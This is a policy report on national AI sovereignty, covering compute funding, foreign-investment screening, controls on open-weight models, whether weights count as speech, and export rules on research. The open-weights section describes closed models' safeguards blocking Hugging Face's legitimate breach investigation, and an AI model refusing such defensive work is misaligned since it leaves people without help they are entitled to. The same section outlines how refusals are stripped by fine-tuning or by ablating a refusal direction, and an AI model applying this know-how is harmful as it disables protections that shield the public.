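| Canada | C$2 billion computing strategy; up to C$1.6 billion for Cohere | C$1.7 billion of new infrastructure from Cohere by 2030 | About 3 per cent |
| Britain | £500 million for AI companies; £1.1 billion for AI hardware | Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 chips | 0.4 per cent |
| European Union | €20 billion planned for AI gigafactories | Up to five planned sites, with about 100,000 chips each | About 16 per cent per site |
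| South Korea | About 530 billion won for a national model competition | Up to 50,000 Blackwell chips for the government, from a 2025 agreement with Nvidia | About 8 per cent |
| Japan | More than 10 trillion yen for chips and AI by 2030 | ABCI 3.0, a public AI supercomputer, with 6,128 chips | 0.4 per cent |

The Canadian share assumes that an installed Blackwell chip costs about US$60,000, including its server and its part of the building. Several entries are plans, whereas Colossus 2 is already running. The table also leaves out private data centres, which matter a great deal in South Korea because most of the 260,000 chips in the agreement with Nvidia were for companies such as Samsung and Hyundai.

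Isambard-AI, at 40 per cent of its top speed, would need this long for a training run of 10^25 operations:

10^25 ÷ (5,448 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 4.6 million seconds, or 53 days

A training run of 10^26 operations would take the machine about a year and a half, compared with two days for Colossus 2. Researchers could not use the machine for anything else during the run.

Canada's computing strategy pays for both public supercomputers and commercial data centres (Sandle, *Canada cannot rent its AI future forever*, 2026). In October 2026 Prime Minister Carney added the government's stake in Cohere. *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) says the company will create at least 1,000 technical jobs by 2030 and be able to develop "far more advanced" models. So far Cohere has not competed to build the most capable general-purpose models.

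Britain's Sovereign AI Unit, which manages the £500 million fund, buys stakes in young companies instead of commissioning a national model. Ministers expect Britain's best opportunities to be in hardware, and their hardware plan includes up to £400 million to buy new kinds of chip. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, told the Lords that the institute could lead a team to train a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars".

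His figure is plausible for a modest model. At US$2 an hour for each H100, the computing for a training run of 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million. Salaries, data and failed experiments would add a good deal. But the leading laboratories had reached that scale by 2023, so such a model would be useful for public services but would not replace Mythos 5. The minister promised only to raise the proposal with her department.

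The EU already has 19 smaller AI Factories, which give companies and researchers access to public supercomputers. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* puts the EU's share of the world's investment in AI start-ups at about 6 per cent. It also reports fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates for each vacancy for advanced AI engineers, so new data centres could lack people to use them. The think tank would rather support European developers through the €2 trillion that EU public bodies spend each year on goods and services. Mistral, the strongest of these developers, has also raised private money, including €1.3 billion from the Dutch machine maker ASML in 2025.

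In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams to compete at building AI models. It gave them chips and data, and planned to drop the weakest at regular intervals until two remained in 2027. The ministry wants the models to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver, the country's largest internet company, partly because its model used trained components from Alibaba's Qwen. The judges wanted a model that Koreans had trained themselves, even if a foreign component worked better.

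Japan has spent much more on making chips than on models, including heavy support for Rapidus, a new company that aims to produce leading-edge chips in Hokkaido. It also subsidises computing time for Japanese model developers. Daiwa Institute of Research (2026) recommends a domestic AI base for Japan but also wants the government to use several foreign suppliers and help write the American safety standards, since much of Japan's access will depend on those standards.

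### How far behind the national models are

Mistral's models trail the leading American and Chinese ones by six to 12 months on standard benchmarks and cost more per token, according to the Centre for Future Generations. No equally good estimate exists for Canadian, Korean or Japanese models. South Korea's target of 95 per cent cannot be converted into months, and a model could reach it on easy tests while failing at the hardest tasks. The gap in hacking ability is probably wider than the gap in general ability, as it was for China's Kimi K3.

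A delay of six to 12 months would hardly matter to a tax office that wants letters summarised, but it would matter to a bank looking for flaws in its software before attackers find them. According to the Stanford memo, it is critical to distinguish work that needs frontier AI from work for which "good enough" AI will do, and national plans often leave this unresolved. Governments that do not make the distinction may pay for a frontier model when they need a reliable ordinary one.

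Many national models also build on foreign ones. CNAS's Sovereign AI Index lists 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by one of the index's compilers, reports that 50 of these projects are language models and that the developers of 40 have disclosed how they built them. Of those 40, 17 were built from scratch and 23 were built at least partly on an existing open-weight model. American companies supplied nearly two-thirds of these base models, and Meta's Llama accounted for 14 of the 36 uses.

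No government can take back a Llama model that Greece has already downloaded and adapted. But Greek developers will eventually need a newer base model, and Meta has said that its recent Muse Spark model is not suitable for open release in its current form. European projects increasingly train models from scratch, which avoids this dependence but costs more.

### Screening foreign buyers

A country can also lose a developer if a foreign company buys it. Investment screening lets a government review such a purchase and attach conditions to it or block it.

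Under Britain's National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, a buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25 per cent of a company in any of 17 sensitive sectors, including AI. Ministers can also examine other deals, including those that involve only a licence or a piece of equipment. The first deal they blocked, in July 2022, was a licence that would have given a Chinese company vision-sensing technology from the University of Manchester.

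Under the Investment Canada Act, Canada's cabinet can block or reverse a foreign investment of any size that would injure national security. In 2020 the American firm ServiceNow agreed to buy Element AI, a Montreal developer that had received public support, for a reported US$230 million, and the Canadian government let the sale proceed.

Canada is investing in Cohere to try to prevent another such sale. In *Why Canada invested in Cohere* (Soltys, 2026), Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, describes equity stakes as part of a strategy to stop AI champions from leaving. Cohere must remain incorporated and headquartered in Canada, and the government will pay in stages while checking the company's progress. The staged payments give officials leverage over Cohere until the last one is made. After that, they will depend on the contract and their votes as a shareholder. *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake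 in Cohere comes with a promise to stay* (Potter, 2026) reports that the funding round could reach $7 billion, in which case Ottawa would supply less than a quarter of the money. Nvidia, the American company that supplies Cohere's chips, is also taking a stake.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign takeovers of American businesses and some smaller stakes in companies with sensitive technology. Qualifying investors from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand are exempt from some of these rules, mainly those covering stakes that do not give control. A qualifying Canadian fund can invest in an American AI developer more easily than a Japanese fund can, but CFIUS could still review either fund if it tried to take over the company.

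American rules also limit outbound investment. Since January 2025, the Treasury has prohibited Americans from making certain investments in Chinese developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and required them to report some investments in developers of smaller models. Congress put the programme into statute in December 2025. It is meant to keep American money and business expertise from helping Chinese laboratories, and does not affect investment in Mistral or Cohere. A European or Japanese investor with no American owner can still put money into a Chinese laboratory unless its own government objects, which is why the American government has wanted allies to adopt similar rules.

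### Google's purchase of DeepMind

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a young London research company, for a reported £400 million. Ministers had almost no power to stop the takeover because DeepMind had very little to sell. Outside special cases such as defence contractors, they could generally intervene only if the company being bought had at least £70 million in British turnover or the merger created or enlarged a 25 per cent share of a market.

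Today's act has no turnover threshold, but it still might not have required Google to notify the government of the sale. Under the act's regulations, AI work is sensitive only if it is used to identify people or objects, or for advanced robotics or cybersecurity. In 2014, DeepMind was best known for software that had taught itself to play Atari games. Ministers could have chosen to examine the sale anyway, but they would have needed unusual foresight to see a threat in a game-playing program and a buyer from Britain's closest ally.

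If the British government had intervened in Google's purchase of DeepMind, it would more likely have imposed conditions than blocked the sale. It could have required DeepMind to keep its headquarters in London, but Google did that anyway. A guarantee that British public bodies could always use DeepMind's models would have been more valuable, but hard to enforce if Washington ordered Google to cut off access, because Google would have had to break one country's law to obey the other's.

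Blocking the sale would have kept DeepMind British but might have left it small. The company needed a great deal of money and computing power for years before it had products. Its 2019 accounts show that its parent group waived a debt of £1.1 billion, more than twice the size of Britain's present fund for AI companies. No British investor was offering sums like that in 2014. Screening can prevent a sale, but a government that wants a frontier developer also has to help it find other funding.

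### Four options in the 18 days of June

Allies that want to avoid another cutoff can build their own models, pool their efforts, keep copies of open-weight models or sign contracts with several suppliers. The June order is a useful test because it was short and covered only two models, but a year without any American model would be a much harder test.

| Option | From 12 to 30 June 2026 | In a year without any American model |
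|---|---|---|
| Full independence | Ordinary work continues; no equal to Mythos 5 | Ordinary work continues, if chips and staff hold out |
| Pooling among middle powers | No help, because no shared frontier model existed | Possibly a better model than any member could build alone |
| Stockpiled open-weight models | Ordinary work continues on chips already in place | Models age unless developers elsewhere release new ones |
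| Contracts with several suppliers | Customers switch to another model, often the same day | Only the non-American suppliers are left |

Full independence would have achieved little in June. A French ministry with its own model could have kept drafting letters and writing code, but so could a ministry using Anthropic's older Opus 4.8, which stayed on sale. Allies lost the best available tool for finding software flaws. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the order also covered cyber defenders in partner countries. A national model six to 12 months behind could not have replaced that tool. Independence would help much more in a long, general cutoff, but such a cutoff is less likely because it would cost American companies most of their foreign revenue.

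Pooling computing power could narrow the gap. The Canadian, British, Korean and Japanese computing power in the earlier table comes to about 12 per cent of Colossus 2. Adding all five EU gigafactories would raise the total to about 90 per cent, if the EU builds them and members agree to link the scattered machines or divide the work. In April, Britain's technology secretary said her country would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada on AI security, not on a common model (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)).

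The Stanford memo discusses a "third stack", a set of open models and varied hardware that would compete with the American and Chinese stacks. According to the memo, this could work only if the member countries agreed on standards for buying AI and bought it together. Each government would be tempted to favour its own companies, and Washington could offer individual countries better terms to stay out. A shared model would also need rules to stop the country that hosts it from cutting off the others.

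Stockpiling open-weight models is the cheapest of these options. A South Korean bank with Kimi K2.7 on its own computers could have kept looking for at least some flaws in June, because Anthropic found that this model could detect those in Amazon's report. But the bank would have needed chips, engineers and a tested system before the order arrived. The Centre for Future Generations also warns that open weights come without the safety tools and support that closed providers sell.

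Contracts with several suppliers would have protected customers best in June. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a close match in hacking ability, stayed on sale, so a customer that had already tested it could have moved most of its work within hours. *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026), a note by the law firm Bristows, treats the suspension as a contractual issue as well as one of sovereignty. An American supplier can agree in a contract to provide notice, a refund or help with moving, but the contract cannot oblige it to disobey its government.

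Carney's comparison with 2008 shows the limit of this option. Suppose each American developer has a 10 per cent chance of being cut off from foreigners in a given year, made up of 7.5 points for orders against that developer alone and 2.5 points for orders against all of them. The chance of losing two American suppliers in the same year is then:

0.025 + 0.975 × 0.075² ≈ 0.03, or 3 per cent

A second American supplier reduces the risk from 10 per cent to 3. A third reduces it only to about 2.5, because the American suppliers share nearly all the remaining risk. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why an ally with two American suppliers gains more from a European contract or a stockpiled model than from a third American one.

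None of this gives a power company abroad the newest flaw-finding model during a cutoff. To secure that access, an ally needs a reliable American promise or something to withhold in return. After the order, experts quoted in The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026) urged South Korea to use its place in the chip supply chain as leverage. Samsung and SK hynix sell more than four-fifths of the world's high-bandwidth memory, so the threat would be serious, but it would also endanger two of South Korea's most profitable exporters. The Stanford memo warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once before its customers look for other suppliers.

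## Open-weight models and the limits of national control

A government that stockpiles open-weight models depends on developers being willing to publish them. Chinese companies make most of the strongest ones, and in 2026 officials in both Washington and Beijing considered limiting their release. Either government has far more power over a model before its developer publishes the weights than afterwards, when anyone may have a copy.

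### What a developer gives up

If a company finds that a customer is using its hosted model to hack into banks, it can close the account, add a filter or withdraw the model. A developer that has published a model's weights has no such control over copies that others have downloaded. It can delete its own download page and offer a safer version, but people who have the original can keep using it.

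Users can also remove the safeguards. The developer of a hosted model usually trains it to refuse dangerous requests and runs separate classifiers on its own servers to monitor conversations. A downloaded model therefore lacks the classifiers unless the user installs some. The trained refusals come with the weights, but a user can undo them by training the model further on examples in which it complies.

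Another method needs no further training. An engineer records the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, and finds the direction r in which the two differ most. The engineer then edits each table of weights W that feeds into that activity:

W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

This removes the part of W that points in direction r (a vector of length one). The edited model largely stops refusing and keeps most of its other abilities. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites research from May 2026 showing that people can strip the safeguards from open-weight models quickly and easily. Stripping them was hardly necessary for Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released that July, because UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during their tests.

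Nobody can watch how people use a downloaded model. Anthropic discovered a Chinese-backed hacking campaign in 2025 because the hackers were using its servers. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company would have seen their requests.

The main practical limit on who can run open-weight models is hardware. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at two bytes each would fill the memory of 70 Nvidia H100s, though compressed versions need less. Running the most capable open models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of equipment, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). That stops most amateurs from running such a model at home, but it would not stop an intelligence agency, and a criminal can rent the chips.

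### What everyone else gains

Researchers who have a model's weights can study its internals, alter it and repeat an experiment on the same version years later. With a hosted model, they can study only what the developer lets them see, and the developer may retire the model before a study is finished. Much academic safety research therefore relies on open weights. Even with open weights, developers seldom publish the training data, and nobody can reliably find a hidden flaw by examining the weights.

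Open-weight models also help defenders. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the days it would normally have taken. It ran the model on its own hardware, so it sent no sensitive data to anyone else.

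Open models also put pressure on prices. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, reports that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026. OpenRouter lets developers switch easily between models, so it attracts people who compare prices. Its figures exclude large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

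For states without a frontier developer, the main benefit of open weights is independence, and many national models already build on them. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, thinks governments overestimate this benefit. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026), she accepts that a country can keep a downloaded model forever, but points out that the country still needs chips, engineers and the next release. The "sovereign" AI system that Malaysia announced in 2025 ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei's chips. The government retracted the announcement within a day, under American pressure.

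Sharma compares this with Huawei's telephone networks, which became very expensive to replace once countries had built around them. The comparison is weaker for models so far, because a ministry can still switch models fairly cheaply. It would be stronger if the ministry's software and staff came to depend on one Chinese family of models.

### How good the best open models are

Most Chinese AI laboratories publish their models' weights, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a study for the USCC, a US congressional commission. The best-known of these developers are Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. American companies also release open models, but they keep their strongest ones closed.

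In October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of its index, which combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. The scores for smaller and already downloadable models come from a Chinese news report, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (Yang, 2026).

| Model | Developer | Weights in late October 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
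| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Closed | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Closed | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | Promised by 4 November | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | Published | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Published | 32 |

The gap between the best closed model and the best open one was 12 points on the new version of the index, compared with 3 on the previous version. The new version relies mainly on tests whose questions or answers are private. Some open models may have done well on the older tests because their training data included similar questions. But the new version also gives more weight to long practical tasks, and open models may have a weakness there that the previous version didn't show.

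The 12-point gap depends on Moonshot keeping its promise to publish K3.1 Pro. Among models that anyone could already download, the gap was 26 points. DeepSeek's model did much better on one of the nine tests, which measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept the model's code. It scored 28 per cent, slightly ahead of Gemini 4 Argon.

Estimates in months are closer together. Uren reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag of leading open-weight models at four to seven months, based on Chinese models from mid-April. In the week of K3's launch, the researcher Nathan Lambert estimated in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that the model had cut the gap to perhaps three to five months, down from six to nine. The October results suggest that three months is too short.

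K3 also narrowed the gap in hacking ability but did not close it. In the simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking in June, reached step 11. K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it initial access. Moonshot published the weights four days after that assessment, so nobody can now remove this ability from the copies people have.

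### The argument in Washington

In July 2024 NTIA, the Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications policy, advised the Biden administration not to restrict the open-weight models then available, but to monitor their risks and prepare to act if the evidence changed. NTIA considered the danger that hostile states would use open models for military planning and intelligence, or to get around American chip controls. But it wanted evidence of marginal risk, the danger that open weights add to what people can already do with closed models and other tools. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 also exempted published weights.

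K3 reopened the question because it was far closer to the frontier. The Nasdaq index fell 1.4 per cent the day after the launch, in a sell-off that had already begun, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". By September, Sharma reports, the administration was also considering an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

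Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) objects that these measures have the wrong target. The government's accusations concerned fraudulent accounts and smuggled chips, and a company can use both while keeping its own model closed.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works on strategy at OpenAI, calls open weights "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in new frontier models. If a free model of similar quality appears a few months after each release, the developer can charge a high price only during those months. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because investors can also profit from selling chips and services to people who use free models. And people who think frontier AI is advancing too fast may see slower investment as an advantage.

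The technology industry replied with an open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 230 companies and organisations signed it, including Nvidia, Google, Meta and Amazon. OpenAI also signed, despite Ball's complaint, but Anthropic is not listed. The letter argues that open weights give small companies access to advanced AI and protect customers from being locked into one supplier. It asks Congress and the administration to avoid premature restrictions and to deal with unlawful copying separately from ordinary distillation.

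Many of the signatories would profit from this policy. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent computers to them. The letter concedes that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. This is a good argument against a complete ban, but it does not show that publishing every new model immediately is safe.

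### Beijing's draft export controls

China's president, Xi Jinping, told a conference in Shanghai on 17 July that the world should encourage open-source AI and strengthen safeguards against losing control of AI. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models, with options as strict as forbidding publication.

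Webster thinks Beijing has tolerated open releases because they spread Chinese technology and bring business to Chinese cloud companies. He doubts that fear of dissidents would end this policy, since the state already watches its internet closely. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese targets would be more likely to end it.

On 16 October China's government published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on the state's most sensitive data. The ban would also cover AI agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or central government work. Exports of other technologies would need a licence.

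According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft excludes technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, so K3's published weights should be exempt. It also promises simpler licensing for open-source exports, but officials could still use the licence requirement to delay or refuse a new model's publication. The draft would still let foreign customers use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces.

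An ally could therefore lose access to downloadable Chinese models, the only ones that give it independence, while keeping access to hosted ones. The American order of June 2026 did roughly the opposite, stopping hosted access but not restricting published weights.

The consultation closed on 15 November, with final rules to follow. Observers disagree about what the draft means. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) calls it part of the ministry's routine management of technology trade, whereas CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open weights. Fedasiuk's *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (2026) had predicted two weeks earlier that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. The Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing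 its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply but is not doing so now.

The last reading fits the text best. It also fits the approach that *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) had described in August, under which developers would release basic models freely, submit frontier models for a security review and keep the most sensitive ones in China.

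### Open models under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places fewer duties on developers of open models, but only for models below the frontier. A developer that publishes the weights and architecture of such a model under a free and open licence does not have to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to companies that build on it, or appoint a European representative. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

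These exemptions don't apply to models that count as having systemic risk, and they require a genuinely open licence. K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot, so K3 would probably not qualify, whatever its training compute.

If the Commission ordered a developer to withdraw an open model, the developer would stop offering downloads, but every existing copy would keep running. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) warns that Europeans who adopt Chinese open models uncritically only exchange one dependence for another.

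### What a ban could reach

An American ban on open weights could apply to four groups, with different results.

| Target | What the government could do | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
| American developers | Forbid them to publish weights | Chinese and European releases |
| Hosting sites | Make American sites such as Hugging Face remove the files | Foreign sites, file-sharing networks and existing copies |
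| Cloud providers | Forbid them to run named models for customers | Foreign clouds, and organisations with their own chips |
| Users | Forbid downloading or use | Private use that nobody can detect |

A ban on open-weight releases by American developers would be the easiest to enforce but would do little about K3. People who want an open model would have mostly Chinese ones to choose from. Rules for cloud providers would have more effect, because few organisations own enough chips to run the largest models. Such rules would hardly affect smaller models, which run on a single server.

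Putting Moonshot on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of restricted foreign buyers, would require American companies to get a licence before supplying it with controlled goods, so it might have more trouble training its next model. But the listing would not forbid Americans to download K3. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only if they are applied at the right points in the supply chain.

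Restrictions on users are the weakest option. Sharma doubts that a ban on downloading would be lawful, and notes that every limit Congress has enacted applies to the government's own purchases and systems. In December 2025, for example, Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models within 30 days. The order protects military data but still lets private companies use the models.

### Bernstein and whether weights are speech

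The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, and courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government tried to limit the spread of encryption software.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused him permission to publish the source code or the paper describing it. Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals court panel ruled two to one in his favour. The majority reasoned that cryptographers express scientific ideas in source code much as mathematicians do in equations. The majority also objected that the licensing rules gave officials wide discretion without firm deadlines or court review.

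*Bernstein v. United States* is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests, because the full appeals court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government then let Bernstein publish before the court could decide. Another appeals court did hold, in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), that the First Amendment protects source code. A third agreed in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), but it upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs because the order targeted what the program did.

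Weights resemble source code in some ways. People share both as files, and both can help others to understand and improve a piece of technology. But there are important differences:

| | Source code | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| How it comes about | A programmer writes it | A training algorithm produces it |
| Whether an expert can read it | Yes | Only by running the model or using special analysis |
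| Main use | Explaining a method and making a program | Making a model run |

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, concludes from such differences that weights are mainly instructions to a machine. He accepts that researchers learn from studying weights but responds with an argument from the legal scholar Orin Kerr that a person can learn how a padlock works by taking it apart, but that does not make the padlock speech. On this view, weights are closest to compiled object code, which courts have generally not treated as protected expression.

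Another article in Lawfare argues the opposite, that language models are models of human expression and therefore have a claim to count as "pure speech". A court that agreed would uphold only restrictions narrowly designed for a compelling purpose. The argument seems to stretch the idea of speech too far, since a model can produce speech even if its weights aren't a message from anyone.

Opponents of a ban have a better argument in the rights of users. The government could not ban a video game merely because nobody reads its object code. A ban on weights might likewise stop people from using a model to write or find information. Rozenshtein replies that most people use hosted models and don't need the weights. His reply was more convincing in 2024 than after June 2026, when an order removed two hosted models overnight. The argument from users' rights could also apply to Chinese models, because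 Americans have some right to receive foreign publications, even though Moonshot has no First Amendment rights in China.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) also says that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but it classifies limits on open release as a prior restraint, a form of advance censorship that courts distrust. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers the question unsettled and would build free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. The objections in *Bernstein* suggest that these protections should include clear criteria, short deadlines and quick review by a judge.

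A rule that delayed one model because tests showed it was dangerous would have a fair chance of surviving in court. A ban on all open weights would be much harder to defend, and one that also covered research papers or source code would probably fail.

### Staged release

Between immediate publication and a permanent ban, a developer can release a model in stages. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends a tiered approach of this kind. A cautious version might look like this:

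1. Government testers and selected defenders get hosted access.
2. The public gets hosted access, with safeguards and monitoring.
3. Approved researchers get the weights.
4. The developer publishes the weights once the remaining danger is low enough.

The delay is mainly meant to give defenders the stronger model before attackers get it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in thezvi, *The Once And Future Fable #5*, that equal access is a bad outcome because attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish fixing their software.

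Moonshot opened hosted access to K3 on 16 July and released the weights on 27 July. The eleven days in between gave the British and American testers time to publish a preliminary assessment, but hospitals and power companies need much longer to repair their systems.

The lag between closed and open models already works as a rough form of staged release. If the best open models are four to seven months behind, people with access to the best closed ones have about that long to find and fix flaws before everyone has the same ability. Allies benefit only if they can use the closed models during that time, but the June order prevented this.

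Staged release has several weaknesses. A single leak can defeat the third stage. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and someone posted them publicly about a week later. Testers can also miss an ability that appears after further training, so they need to try such training themselves before the developer publishes the weights. And delaying release does little for safety if a competitor publishes an equally capable model sooner.

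Someone also has to decide when the danger is low enough to publish the weights. A developer that earns money from hosted access has a reason to wait too long, while one that wants to attract users has a reason to hurry. A public agency could judge more neutrally, but officials who would be blamed for an attack might never approve the final stage. They could use NTIA's test of marginal risk, comparing the new model, with its safeguards removed, against the best weights already available, and allow publication if it adds little to what an attacker can do. A model that adds a great deal would have to wait until defenders had caught up or another developer had published an equally capable one. In the second case, the most permissive country with a capable laboratory would determine how soon other countries allowed publication.

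## Research, staff and publication across borders

American export law generally does not restrict published information, including physics papers and open model weights. It also exempts much unpublished research, as long as the researchers intend to publish it. This fundamental research exclusion lets a Chinese student in an American laboratory discuss an experiment with a supervisor without an export licence. The exclusion is less useful for frontier AI, because the models that most need study belong to companies that keep them secret.

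### The directive of 1985

In the early 1980s the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was building weapons with knowledge from American laboratories. Under pressure from the Pentagon, researchers withdrew about 100 papers from an optics conference in San Diego in August 1982. That year the Pentagon and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American research, sponsored a study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. Corson's panel found that a good deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but little of it through universities and open scientific communication.

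President Reagan issued the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* in 1985. The directive, usually called NSDD-189, states that the results of federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the agency funding the work has to classify it, and should consider whether to do so before awarding the grant. A professor therefore usually knows from the start whether a project is classified.

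The White House (1985) presented the policy as a response to widespread concern that controls aimed at adversaries would restrain scientific exchange. Universities were relieved, but *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned of a loophole. The policy does contain a large exception. It forbids restrictions on unclassified research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", which include export law and any further statutes Congress passes to restrict research.

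### How researchers lose the exclusion

BIS's version of the principle is the section of the export regulations titled *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. It is broader than the directive, since it also covers companies and research that the government does not fund. The researchers must intend to publish and must not have accepted restrictions for commercial or security reasons.

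A university can lose the fundamental research exclusion by signing a contract that restricts publication. A company that sponsors a project may check the paper for proprietary information it supplied, or ask for a short delay to protect a patent, without affecting the exclusion. If it can veto publication for other commercial reasons, the export rules apply to the results until the restriction ends. Researchers can also lose the exclusion by deciding to keep a result confidential. Whether they then need a licence depends on what the information is and who receives it.

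The fundamental research exclusion covers only what the research produces. If a company lends a laboratory controlled technology for an experiment, that technology remains controlled even when the findings are free of controls. BIS applies the same distinction to foreign partners on its Entity List, so an American professor may do fundamental research with a listed Chinese university but may need a licence to send it equipment.

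### A doctoral student and a closed model

Suppose a Chinese citizen is doing a doctorate in Illinois on whether a closed frontier model deceives its users. In the first year, the student asks the model thousands of questions through an ordinary account and publishes the findings, which are fundamental research. The student sees the model's answers but never its weights, so on BIS's long-standing view of remote software, the developer has released no technology.

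The case becomes harder if the student asks about weapons. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) argues that a frontier model's answers can sometimes amount to controlled technology. A responsible student would leave dangerous details out of the paper, but the exclusion does not cover details the student decides not to publish, so on this point it gives careful students less protection than reckless ones.

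In the third year the developer puts a copy of the weights on the university's servers so the student can examine the model's internal activity while it is lying. The weights fall outside the exclusion because they are an input to the research and the developer will not let anyone publish them. Giving the student access would have been a deemed export to China under the Diffusion Rule's entry for model weights, which BIS has since removed.

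| What the student does | Does the exclusion apply? | Is a licence necessary in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the hosted model and publishes the findings | Yes, to the findings | Not normally |
| Keeps a dangerous answer out of the paper | No | Only if the answer contains technology controlled for China |
| Examines the weights at the university | No | Not normally, unless BIS sends an "is informed" letter |
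| Publishes what the weights revealed about deception | Yes, if the developer has no general veto | No |
| Sends the weights to a Chinese university on the Entity List | No | Usually |

Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish because they worry about trade secrets, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). If a university accepted such a restriction in its contract with a developer, a foreign student's ordinary safety research could create export-control problems for the university.

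### Foreign researchers in American AI

Just Security cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in July 2023. It also cites a finding by the research group MacroPolo that 38 per cent of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier.

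A third figure in the article, that 72 per cent of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions, seems too high. It would leave only 28 per cent for China and every other country combined.

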